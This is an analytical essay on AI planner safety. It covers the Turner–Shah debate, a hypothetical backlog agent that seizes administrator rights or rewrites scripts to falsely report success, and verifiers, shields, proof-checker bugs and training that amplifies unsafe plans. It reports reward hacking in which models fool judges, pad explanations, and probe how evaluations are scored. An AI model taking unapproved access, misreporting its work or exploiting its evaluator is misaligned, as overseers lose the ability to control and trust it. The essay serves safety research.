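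The same process could protect a diamond-making agent from its own blind spots. Suppose evaluating one plan involves simulating a hostile superintelligence in detail, and the simulation would persuade the agent to give the plan the highest possible rating. The agent first has to decide whether to evaluate the plan. If it wants diamonds, it predicts that letting something manipulate it will produce few of them, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. In Turner's example, the agent would rate the plan at the largest number the computer can store, but it rates the decision to evaluate the plan at −1. An agent that wanted high ratings could make the same prediction and still run the simulation.

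This is why Turner thinks values can be imperfect. A love of candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy when hungry. A person who lost one rule would still love candy. But a single large error in an evaluator can be disastrous if the proposer searches for plans that exploit it.

These agents can still make mistakes. They might come across an overrated plan by accident, or someone might give them misleading information. One value can also distort how the agent judges a plan by another value. In Turner's example, a taste for luxury leads the agent to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase stimulates the economy, so the plan also appeals to its altruism.

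### Where the few plans come from

People seem to avoid the worst of this problem partly because they consider only a few plans at a time. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an agent safer, because those plans aren't random. Safety depends on how the agent generated them. If the backlog agent's proposer gives plan C (taking administrator rights) a probability of 1%, C will appear in about 3% of batches of three, rising to about 88% if training has raised that probability to 50%.

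Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing and samples five changes to that plan from a learned generator. It predicts their consequences, keeps a change if it leads to more diamonds, and repeats. Shah was surprised, because this looked like an ordinary planner searching for a high score.

Turner answered that an agent's generator and evaluator develop together. A businessman and an animal-welfare activist rate plans differently and also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about what they care about. An agent rewarded in training for high diamond ratings would have learned tricks for raising them, so it would readily propose studying how the evaluator works. An agent trained to get diamonds would have had no practice at this. Turner therefore thinks designers can't predict an agent's behavior by treating its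 generator and evaluator as parts that can be swapped independently.

In the MuZero experiments, search with the learned model did far worse without the learned prior, so a plan generator trained alongside its evaluator can greatly improve performance. But the prior learns to imitate the search's past choices, so it would also learn to propose a harmful plan if the search kept choosing it.

Shah accepted most of what Turner said about history but didn't see how it changed the conclusion. If an agent generates safe plans because of what training rewarded, anyone who argues for building such agents has to explain why training would reward the right things. Shah thought Turner was comparing finished agents and leaving out this explanation.

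### Getting the wrong values

An agent can go wrong without fooling itself if it learns the wrong values. The story assumes that the mother gets a son who values hard work, but Shah asked why she wouldn't get one who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, engineers might mistakenly reward the diamond-maker for holding a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, which could teach it to value pictures. Or they might reward it for making pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with quartz.

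Turner agrees that a superintelligent agent with badly wrong values would be fatal, but thinks smaller differences in values are usually tolerable. For example, a child who likes mochas isn't searching for drinks that a latte-loving parent would overrate. Shah replied that slightly wrong values may be just as dangerous as a slightly wrong evaluator, because the agent uses all its intelligence to pursue them. The mocha example is reassuring mainly because the child has little power over what the parent drinks.

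Byrnes made a related objection. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to make diamonds, but the agent's idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The programmer might see the agent's plan as exploiting a loophole, while the agent sees it as a clever way to make lots of diamonds. An agent that avoids fooling itself would still have no reason to avoid this plan. Byrnes thought this was the same conflict as in the evaluator design, but easier to overlook because it involves the programmer, who is outside the system. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

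Shah also argued that an evaluator doesn't need to be perfect, as long as the proposer can't exploit its remaining errors. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and refuse to let the agent become smarter until the evaluator had improved too. An agent with its own values would need similar care. Suppose the diamond-maker finds a process that saves energy but adds impurities. Across a huge number of factories, even a 0.001% saving is large, so the agent has a strong incentive to stretch its idea of what counts as a diamond. An evaluator can also leave a question open, for example by giving the highest rating to a plan for finding out whether people would prefer sapphires.

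Turner summarised the disagreement by estimating how hard each of them considered four tasks:

| Task | Turner | Shah, as Turner understood him |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent aim for an evaluator's ratings | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Make the evaluator good enough for that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Make an agent hold a chosen value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choose a value that leads to good results | Hard | Hard |

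By these estimates, even Shah thought the evaluator was somewhat harder to get right. The choice may matter less for training than for theory. Shah expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to have their own values, even if engineers train them with elaborate evaluators, and Turner agrees that such training would produce agents with their own values.

### A plan that fools the evaluator and a plan that doesn't

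Plan C really would finish nearly all the transfers, so it doesn't exploit an error in the backlog agent's evaluator. An agent that valued finished transfers for their own sake, and didn't care about scores, would also choose C.

Turner's argument applies better to a fourth plan, D, in which the agent rewrites the scripts to report success whether or not any data arrives. Suppose the evaluator relies on those reports and gives D a score of 99. An agent that aims for high scores chooses D. An agent that values finished transfers rather than high scores rejects D, which would finish none, and chooses C. Only an agent that also values staying within its permissions chooses B and asks an administrator.

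Even the agent that chooses B has little reason to avoid thinking about C. Turner's diamond-maker avoids simulating a hostile superintelligence because simulating one is itself dangerous. But the backlog agent does no harm by noticing a flaw that would let it take administrator rights, and the company would want to know about the flaw. The best outcome is for the agent to consider C, reject it and report the flaw. This requires its values to act as an evaluator and judge C correctly.

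For the agent never to consider C, its values would have to interrupt it sooner. But the early steps towards C are ordinary debugging, so an agent averse to them would struggle to repair the scripts. If the agent is averse only to steps that lead towards unauthorised access, it has to predict where they lead, so it has already considered C in outline.

The prediction can also fail. One commenter imagined someone who avoids spiders but agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet, without picturing the night in enough detail to think of spiders. Similarly, the backlog agent might edit a configuration file to restart a transfer without realising that the edit also widens its access. Its dislike of unauthorised access, though genuine, would then not affect its choice.

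### Asking for unusual ideas

Habits are a weaker guide in unfamiliar situations. In another objection, a commenter puts the hard-working boy on a tropical island, where he has recorded lectures, an ocean outside and a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His old habits were suited to classrooms and distracting friends, so to get anything done he has to make "working hard" an explicit goal, look for new sources of distraction and invent rules for avoiding them. The objector thinks capable agents will increasingly work this way, and that they can introduce errors when they turn their habits into explicit goals. Someone replies that the boy's existing values would still have to prompt him to adopt the goal and stick to it.

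That reply explains why he would keep trying, but not why his new rules would be right. If the backlog agent turned its caution into the rule "never run a command that changes access rights", the rule would not cover the configuration file.

A deliberate search for unusual ideas also gives the agent more chances to make this mistake. Suppose one in 20 of its ideas is some version of C, and it fails to recognise 5% of those versions as unauthorised access. If the failures are independent, the chance of missing at least one is about 1% with five ideas and 39% with 200. The agent would probably choose a version it missed, since that plan is still expected to finish 95% of the transfers. Turner's sketched program samples only five changes at a time, but it would reach 200 after 40 rounds.

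Turner anticipated a version of this objection and presented it as one Nate Soares might raise. A smarter agent implicitly considers more options, so it might run into the same errors that an agent aiming for high scores would seek out. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become smarter in a way that led it to delude itself. It would foresee the danger and search differently. The backlog agent could likewise check unusual ideas more carefully or limit how many it generates, but it would have reason to do so only if it knew that it sometimes fails to recognise unauthorised access.

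A good generator could help in the meantime. One participant compared planning to drawing 10,000 images from a model that generates realistic faces, then keeping the five that a flawed face detector rates highest. The participant predicted that all five would be faces, because the model rarely produces anything else. A search over every possible arrangement of pixels would instead find meaningless patterns that the detector rates highly. This is a good reason to expect a sensible generator to avoid bizarre plans, but it might still propose C, which isn't bizarre.

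In the same discussion, one side argued that if an agent that has learned to earn money by doing tasks can think of opening a printing shop, it can also think of printing counterfeit money. The other side agreed, but said the agent wouldn't particularly want to, because training had never rewarded anything specific to counterfeiting. That defence is weaker for C, because training would have rewarded most of the steps that lead to it.

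### What the participants say now, and what trained models do

Turner later reread the essay and still liked it, calling it a "medium-sized insight" that sometimes applies to people and might eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to act as agents.

Byrnes has since described three arguments for expecting ruthless AI that cares only about consequences: the external competition, internal competition and training arguments. He considers all three "directionally valid". In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer was surprised that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. They discuss why a future superintelligence might still be ruthless, and the interview refers to a "thin layer" of consequentialism added by further training after a model has learned to predict text.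 If the layer is thin, current agents may behave well more because of the human writing they learned from than because of any stable value, and heavier training on results could weaken that behaviour.

Good behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent rejected C or never thought of it. The draft-picking experiments of Segan and colleagues come closer to testing this, although their game program has no values in Turner's sense. Training under a ban on rare teams made the proposer less likely to propose them, but once the researchers lifted the ban, the search returned to many of them because the evaluator still rated them highly.

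A similar test could work for the backlog agent. Testers could ask it for one plan, then for 200 unusual ones, and count how many versions of C it proposed, rejected or failed to recognise. The agent's written reasoning would help when it mentions C, but a model can also consider a plan without writing it down. If C appeared only in the longer list, it would be missing from ordinary runs because of the agent's habits and the small number of plans it normally considers. The versions it failed to recognise would show how often its values fail to identify C when C comes up.

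## What do verifiers that reject unsafe plans add?

A company that can't be sure what its agent values can still use a verifier to block any plan that breaks a written requirement, such as "the agent never changes its own access rights". How much safety this adds depends mainly on whether the verifier ever accepts a plan it should have blocked.

### Verifiers that never accept a bad plan

A sound verifier never accepts a plan that breaks the stated requirement, though it may reject some plans that meet it. If the planner executes only accepted plans, every plan it executes meets the requirement, no matter how bad the proposer is or how many plans it generates. The proposer still affects how long the planner takes to find an acceptable plan, and how good that plan is in ways the requirement doesn't cover.

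Safety then depends on having the right requirement. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied permission rules that decide whether a software agent may use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the agent's role and its authorisation level. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out the correct decision for every one. The researchers tested checkers that were missing one rule, as if the company had forgotten to update them. These checkers applied their remaining rules perfectly but still got between 2.3% and 10.1% of the combinations wrong, depending on which rule was missing.

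If the requirement concerns the consequences of a plan, the verifier also needs a world model to predict them. For example, editing a configuration file is harmless unless some program reads the file and grants access because of the edit. If the world model leaves out that program, the verifier can accept a version of plan C even if its reasoning is correct.

A safety requirement only has to exclude harmful plans, so specifying one may take far less information than specifying an objective that is safe to maximise. But doing nothing meets most safety requirements, so the planner still needs an evaluator to choose a useful plan.

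### What a 1% error rate does

Most verifiers are fallible. Suppose 1% of the backlog agent's proposals are safe, and the verifier accepts every safe plan and 1% of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts all 100 safe plans and 99 of the 9,900 unsafe plans, so only about half of the accepted plans are safe. If half the proposals are safe instead, it accepts 5,000 safe plans and 50 unsafe ones, so 99% of the accepted plans are safe.

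Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general formula. If π is the share of proposals that are safe, T the share of safe plans that the verifier accepts, and F the share of unsafe plans that it accepts, then the safe share of accepted plans is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

| Proposals that are safe | Unsafe plans accepted | Accepted plans that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
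| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 99.99% |
| Any share above zero | 0% | 100% |

If a verifier accepts a fraction T of safe plans and a fraction F of unsafe ones, an accepted plan's odds of being safe are T/F times a proposed plan's odds. When T is 100% and F is 1%, that multiplier is 100. The proposer still matters when the verifier is fallible, because improving the proposed plans' odds tenfold helps as much as cutting F to a tenth.

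Drawing more plans doesn't raise the share of accepted plans that are safe. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that when the planner picks at random among the accepted plans, its chance of executing a safe one is the share from the formula above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N plans. In the example with 1% safe proposals, a planner that draws 100 plans executes a safe one 44% of the time, an unsafe one 43% of the time, and none 13% of the time because the verifier rejects them all. With 1,000 plans, the verifier almost always accepts at least one, and the chance of executing a safe plan levels off at 50%.

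The results are much worse if the unsafe plans are versions of C, which score higher than the safe plans, and the planner executes the highest-scoring plan that the verifier accepts. Even if half of the proposals are safe, the verifier has a 39% chance of accepting at least one unsafe plan in a batch of 100, and a 99% chance in a batch of 1,000. If it accepts one, the planner will execute an unsafe plan, although 99% of the accepted plans are safe. A fallible verifier therefore gives more protection if the search is small or the planner chooses among accepted plans at random.

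### Software tests as verifiers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of false acceptances on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Language models wrote many programs for each task. The task's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs worked.

Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong than those from stronger models. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that worked was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so they couldn't have caught up with GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

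The researchers then gave each working program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty of up to 8 for each faulty program that passed the original tests. With a penalty of 4, an accepted program is worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own, and at a high enough penalty it was zero.

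More attempts can lower the share of accepted plans that are safe, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the proposed plans are safe for the easier half of the company's jobs, but only 1% are safe for the harder half. If the agent draws one plan per job, 97% of the accepted plans are safe, because nearly all of them are for the easier jobs. If it keeps drawing until it has an accepted plan for every job, the share falls to 75%. A company could limit this effect by telling the agent to give up after a few rejections and report the job as unsolved.

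Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models on HumanEval and found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the original tests. The share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because a strong model's accepted programs can still be more reliable if it writes few enough wrong ones. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% of its accepted programs work. If a strong model is right 87% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 96% of its accepted programs work.

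In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when language models judged answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. Iyengar shows that resetting the threshold can help when the verifier gives a score. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19. Tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to reset.

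### Adding checks or making them stricter

Having several verifiers vote helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers in Iyengar's data passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking the majority of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate with 64 samples by 4.8 points.

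Extra tests have the same limitation. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied verifiers that write their own tests for a program. When those tests shared a false premise about the task, increasing their number from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one set of programming tasks and helped only slightly on another.

A designer can also make a scored verifier stricter by raising the score that a plan needs to be accepted. This improves the accepted plans only while T/F keeps rising. Dorner and colleagues prove that the value this ratio approaches at the strictest thresholds determines how accurate the system can become with unlimited sampling. Tests with a small search budget don't reveal that value. Two verifiers can produce identical results up to a given budget, even if one leads to perfect accuracy beyond it and the other to none.

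### When the proposer learns from the verifier

The 1% error rate in the example is an average over the unsafe plans the proposer currently generates. Suppose the verifier catches every unsafe plan except edits to one kind of configuration file, which make up 1% of the unsafe proposals. If training rewards the proposer for accepted plans, those edits become more common. Once they make up half of the unsafe proposals, the verifier's error rate rises to 50%. Even if half of all proposals are still safe, the safe share of accepted plans drops from 99% to 67%, although the verifier hasn't changed.

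Arunkumar and colleagues measured this kind of drift in a setting where they could compute the true score exactly. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model to explain why a permission rule had allowed or blocked a request. The true score measured how precisely the explanation named the features that mattered. One faulty verifier gave full marks if the named features were enough to determine the decision, even if the explanation also named irrelevant ones.

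After 150 training steps, the faulty verifier scored the model's explanations 0.94 on average, but their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. Training with the exact verifier instead raised the true score to 0.87. In all ten replications, the faulty verifier led to a worse model than the exact verifier did, by varying amounts.

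*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. When a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing a certain word, training ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Substituting a correct checker at every second step prevented such a collapse, but the model kept using the word.

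Designers can look for such errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) generates test cases and looks for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. It warns that finding none shows only that the verifier handled those cases correctly. A capable agent may also investigate the verifier without having been trained against it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how the evaluation was scored.

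### A safety filter around a learned controller

Engineers have long used verifiers to make untrusted controllers safe. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, trusted controller stands by. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the trusted controller could keep the system safe afterwards. If not, the trusted controller takes over. SOOPER, the method that hands control back to a cautious policy, is a learned version of the same idea.

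Suppose a warehouse robot drives at up to 2 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 1 metre to stop from full speed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore lets the learned controller act only while the nearest obstacle is more than 1.2 metres away, and applies the brakes otherwise. The robot will never hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the learned controller proposes. But on a wet floor that halves the braking force, it needs 2 metres to stop from full speed, so it can still crash with the same monitor.

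Shielding applies this idea to each available action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield in four steps:

1. Software turns the environment into a mathematical model of the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of their results.
2. A program uses the model to calculate the risk that each action in each state will lead to a violation of the safety rule.
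3. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above a chosen threshold.
4. The agent learns the task using only the remaining actions.

In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

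The threshold has to suit the length of the task, because small risks add up over many actions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a related problem in language models, where small errors in a verifier that checks unfinished answers can build up as the model writes and cause a catastrophic failure.

The grid world's software already contains the exact rules, which is rarely true of real environments. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) instead builds a shield from data for a restricted class of environments. It uses one set of data to expand the candidate safe region and a separate set to certify it, so that the winner's curse doesn't make the region look safer than it is.

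A shield that uses a wrong model can miss the same danger every time. Khattar and colleagues saw this when they filtered robot actions with a faulty simulator.

### Proving that a plan is safe in a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI system can affect its environment, a safety specification states what must or must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a proof or a limit on the probability of harm.

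For the backlog agent, the world model could list who can edit each file and which account runs each program. The specification could forbid any action that leads a program to run the agent's instructions with rights an administrator hasn't approved. The verifier starts with the files the plan would change. It adds every program that reads those files, then everything those programs could change, and repeats this until the list stops growing. If the list includes an unapproved use of administrator rights, the verifier rejects the plan. This would catch a harmless-looking edit that leads to administrator rights several steps later.

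The world model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. If nobody knows which programs read a file, the model can assume that they all do. The verifier then stays sound but rejects more good plans. If the company's records are poor, the verifier might reject every repair and leave the agent with nothing to do.

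A guarantee is also only as reliable as the model behind it. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk of unauthorised access is at most one in a million if the model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the company can conclude only that the overall risk is at most about 1%. The company could lower that figure by improving the model, but hardly by tightening the proof.

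It is also hard to tell whether a learned model is good enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning and execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model could describe 99.9% of the company's files correctly and be wrong about the one plan C uses. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is still a research proposal, in which agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and designers measure the error this simplification introduces.

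### Proof checkers

Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require a model of the world, because the proof doesn't depend on how a server is set up or how slippery a floor is. Someone states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a person or an AI system supplies a proof. A program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. The check is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

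AI systems can write proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. People spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which has about 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

But the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, a second checker meant to guard against such mistakes, also accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel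 soon afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura wrote that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, a second checker, had caught them all. A second checker therefore offers some protection, though one proof can get past both checkers by exploiting a different flaw in each.

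Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker with its own formal proof of consistency. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker. Users still have to trust the set theory that the proof assumes, the official kernel that checked the proof, and the compiler that builds con-leche. To reduce the risk from the compiler, the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

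Mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel verifies only the statement that someone wrote in the formal language. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The real conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In ordinary Lean arithmetic on natural numbers, subtraction can't go below zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. If a statement tests equality by checking whether the difference is 0, then 3 + 3 counts as a way to make 20, or any other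 even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the misleading statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

Similar gaps occur without any intent to mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, examines the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed the code covered the main results, but a reader could easily assume it did.

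*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, distinguishes three sources of such errors. The translator can mistranslate a clear statement, the original can leave out a necessary detail, or the original can fail to say what its author meant. The statement of Erdős problem 728 was too vague to settle on its own. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when the AI system Aristotle first proved a version of it in January 2026, it wasn't clear what Erdős had intended. Aristotle produced another proof two days later, and the problem now counts as solved.

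Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. A safety specification that uses words such as "harm" or "consent" would need definitions too, and people agree less about what those words mean than mathematicians do about their terms.

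A proof can also establish the right statement in a different way from the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. This matters to readers relying on the written argument, but it doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found similar differences in Anthropic's proof, but its final statement is correct. For a planner, only the final statement matters, because the company needs to know that a plan is safe, not how the proposer arrived at it.

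The company's rule that the agent never changes its own access rights has the same kind of gap. The agent could edit a script that already runs under an administrator's account. The agent's own rights would stay the same, so a sound verifier would accept the plan.

Concrete cases can expose such gaps. Trying the number 20 shows that Karazoupis's statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI systems on their problems, partly to find statements that need correcting. The company could similarly let its planner search for high-scoring plans on an isolated copy of the system, then ask an administrator to read the ones the verifier accepts. Any accepted plan that the administrator would have refused reveals a mistake in the requirement or the world model. A stronger planner could find gaps that this search missed, so the company would have to repeat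 the test whenever it improved the proposer or increased the amount of search.

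## Do limits on the proposer survive further training?

Developers often improve a proposer by training it on the plans that search selected. This makes high-scoring plans more likely to appear in the next search, even if their scores were wrong. The backlog agent's proposer might suggest taking administrator rights in only one of a million plans today, but if search selects that plan, the next round of training could make such suggestions more common.

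### From search results to habits

AlphaZero learned through this loop by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy network to match the share of simulations that the search gave each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 5% and the search used 40% of its simulations on it, training shifts the probability towards 40%, and the next search starts from the new prior. The value network learns from the same games to predict the winner. Because the rules determine who won, further play can correct many of the value network's mistakes.

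Language models usually learn without a tree search. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to a prompt and an evaluator scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

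Suppose a group contains 15 repair plans that score 60 and one version of plan C that scores 95. The average is 62.2 and the standard deviation is 8.5, so C's advantage is 3.9. C would get the same advantage if it scored 61, because a single winner among G plans that otherwise tie always has an advantage of √(G − 1).

The evaluator often stays the same throughout this training, so the proposer learns its errors along with its preferences. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on grade-school maths, with another language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answers, but a model still fooled it with extra brackets and new HTML tags. In one run without any limit on the training, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. After training like this, a small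 search budget can't protect a planner, because even a single draw is likely to be an answer the evaluator overrates.

### Six rounds from rare to likely

Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of proposing C by ten, where the odds are the chance of proposing C divided by the chance of proposing anything else. If the chance of proposing C starts at one in a million, it passes one half after six rounds.

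| Rounds of training | C's prior | Chance that C appears in a test of 100 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 50% | practically 100% |

A company that tested 100 plans after each round would probably not see C until the fourth round, only two rounds before it became the most likely plan.

But training can't reinforce C until the proposer samples it. Blind sampling would need about a million draws to find C the first time. If each later round took a tenth as many draws as the one before, all six rounds would take about 1.1 million, most of them in the first round. That is within reach of ordinary training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts with 16 answers each in every training step. A thousand of those steps would produce 768,000 plans, with a 54% chance of including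 a one-in-a-million C.

An adaptive search would find C much sooner, and training on the separate steps would raise C's probability faster. In the six-step version of C, the proposer gives each step a probability of one in ten. If one round of training multiplies the odds of every step by ten, each step's probability rises to 53% and the whole plan's to about 2%. A second round raises the plan's probability to 60%.

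Training could make C more likely without rewarding it. C's first five steps are ordinary debugging, which the company wants the agent to do well. If training on harmless repairs raised the probability of each of those steps to 90% and left the last at 10%, C's prior would rise from one in a million to about 6%.

### What a KL penalty holds in place

Developers can slow this drift with a KL penalty towards the initial model. With a penalty of strength β, an ideally trained model weights each plan's initial probability by exp(score/β). On a scale from 0 to 1, C scores 0.35 more than a repair. If β is 0.152, training can multiply C's odds relative to a repair by exp(0.35/0.152), or about ten. More rounds won't raise the odds beyond that as long as the penalty still refers to the initial model.

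Some developers move that reference point. Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, which periodically replace the initial model in the penalty with the current one. They show that the ideal result after i rounds with resets is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of only β/i. Six rounds would therefore multiply C's odds by a million. Developers still have a good reason to use resets, which in a summarisation test raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%.

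Even fixed penalties can be too weak to keep a rewarded plan rare. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with a β of 0.05. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then under the formula, training can multiply the odds of the correct answer by e^20, or nearly 500 million. GRPO rescales the scores, which changes the exact figure, but a prior of one in a million would offer little protection with a penalty this weak.

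Several recent training recipes have no such penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer, while Kimi's developers kept it to make training more stable. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Gao and colleagues found that in their runs it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. A rule that checks answers is also less prone to error than a learned reward model, so developers have less reason to keep the trained model close to the initial one.

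Dropping the penalty removes a defence against a bad evaluator and also stops tying the proposer to the initial model's habits, including any that the evaluator doesn't measure. For example, a rule that counts finished transfers may count them all correctly and still reward C.

In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) use a KL penalty to pull a robot's proposer towards its planner. They train the proposer to maximise its estimated value minus λ times its KL divergence from the planner's choices. The proposer ignores those choices at λ = 0 and copies them when λ is very large. Intermediate settings learned faster and performed better than either extreme. They also train a second network to imitate the planner, so that the proposer doesn't follow outdated choices stored from earlier in training. As with the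 related robot methods, a plan that was rare under the proposer then doesn't stay rare if the planner keeps choosing it.

### Penalising steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. The gradient measures how steeply the average score changes as the model's parameters change. Their method subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective, which steers the proposer away from narrow peaks in the score.

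Narrow peaks in the evaluator's scores are suspicious because two nearly identical answers should have nearly the same true value. If the evaluator scores one far above the other, it must be wrong about at least one of them. The evaluator's error is provably at least proportional to how often the proposer generates such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text, so only experiments support using the approach on language models.

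The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems after training, for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

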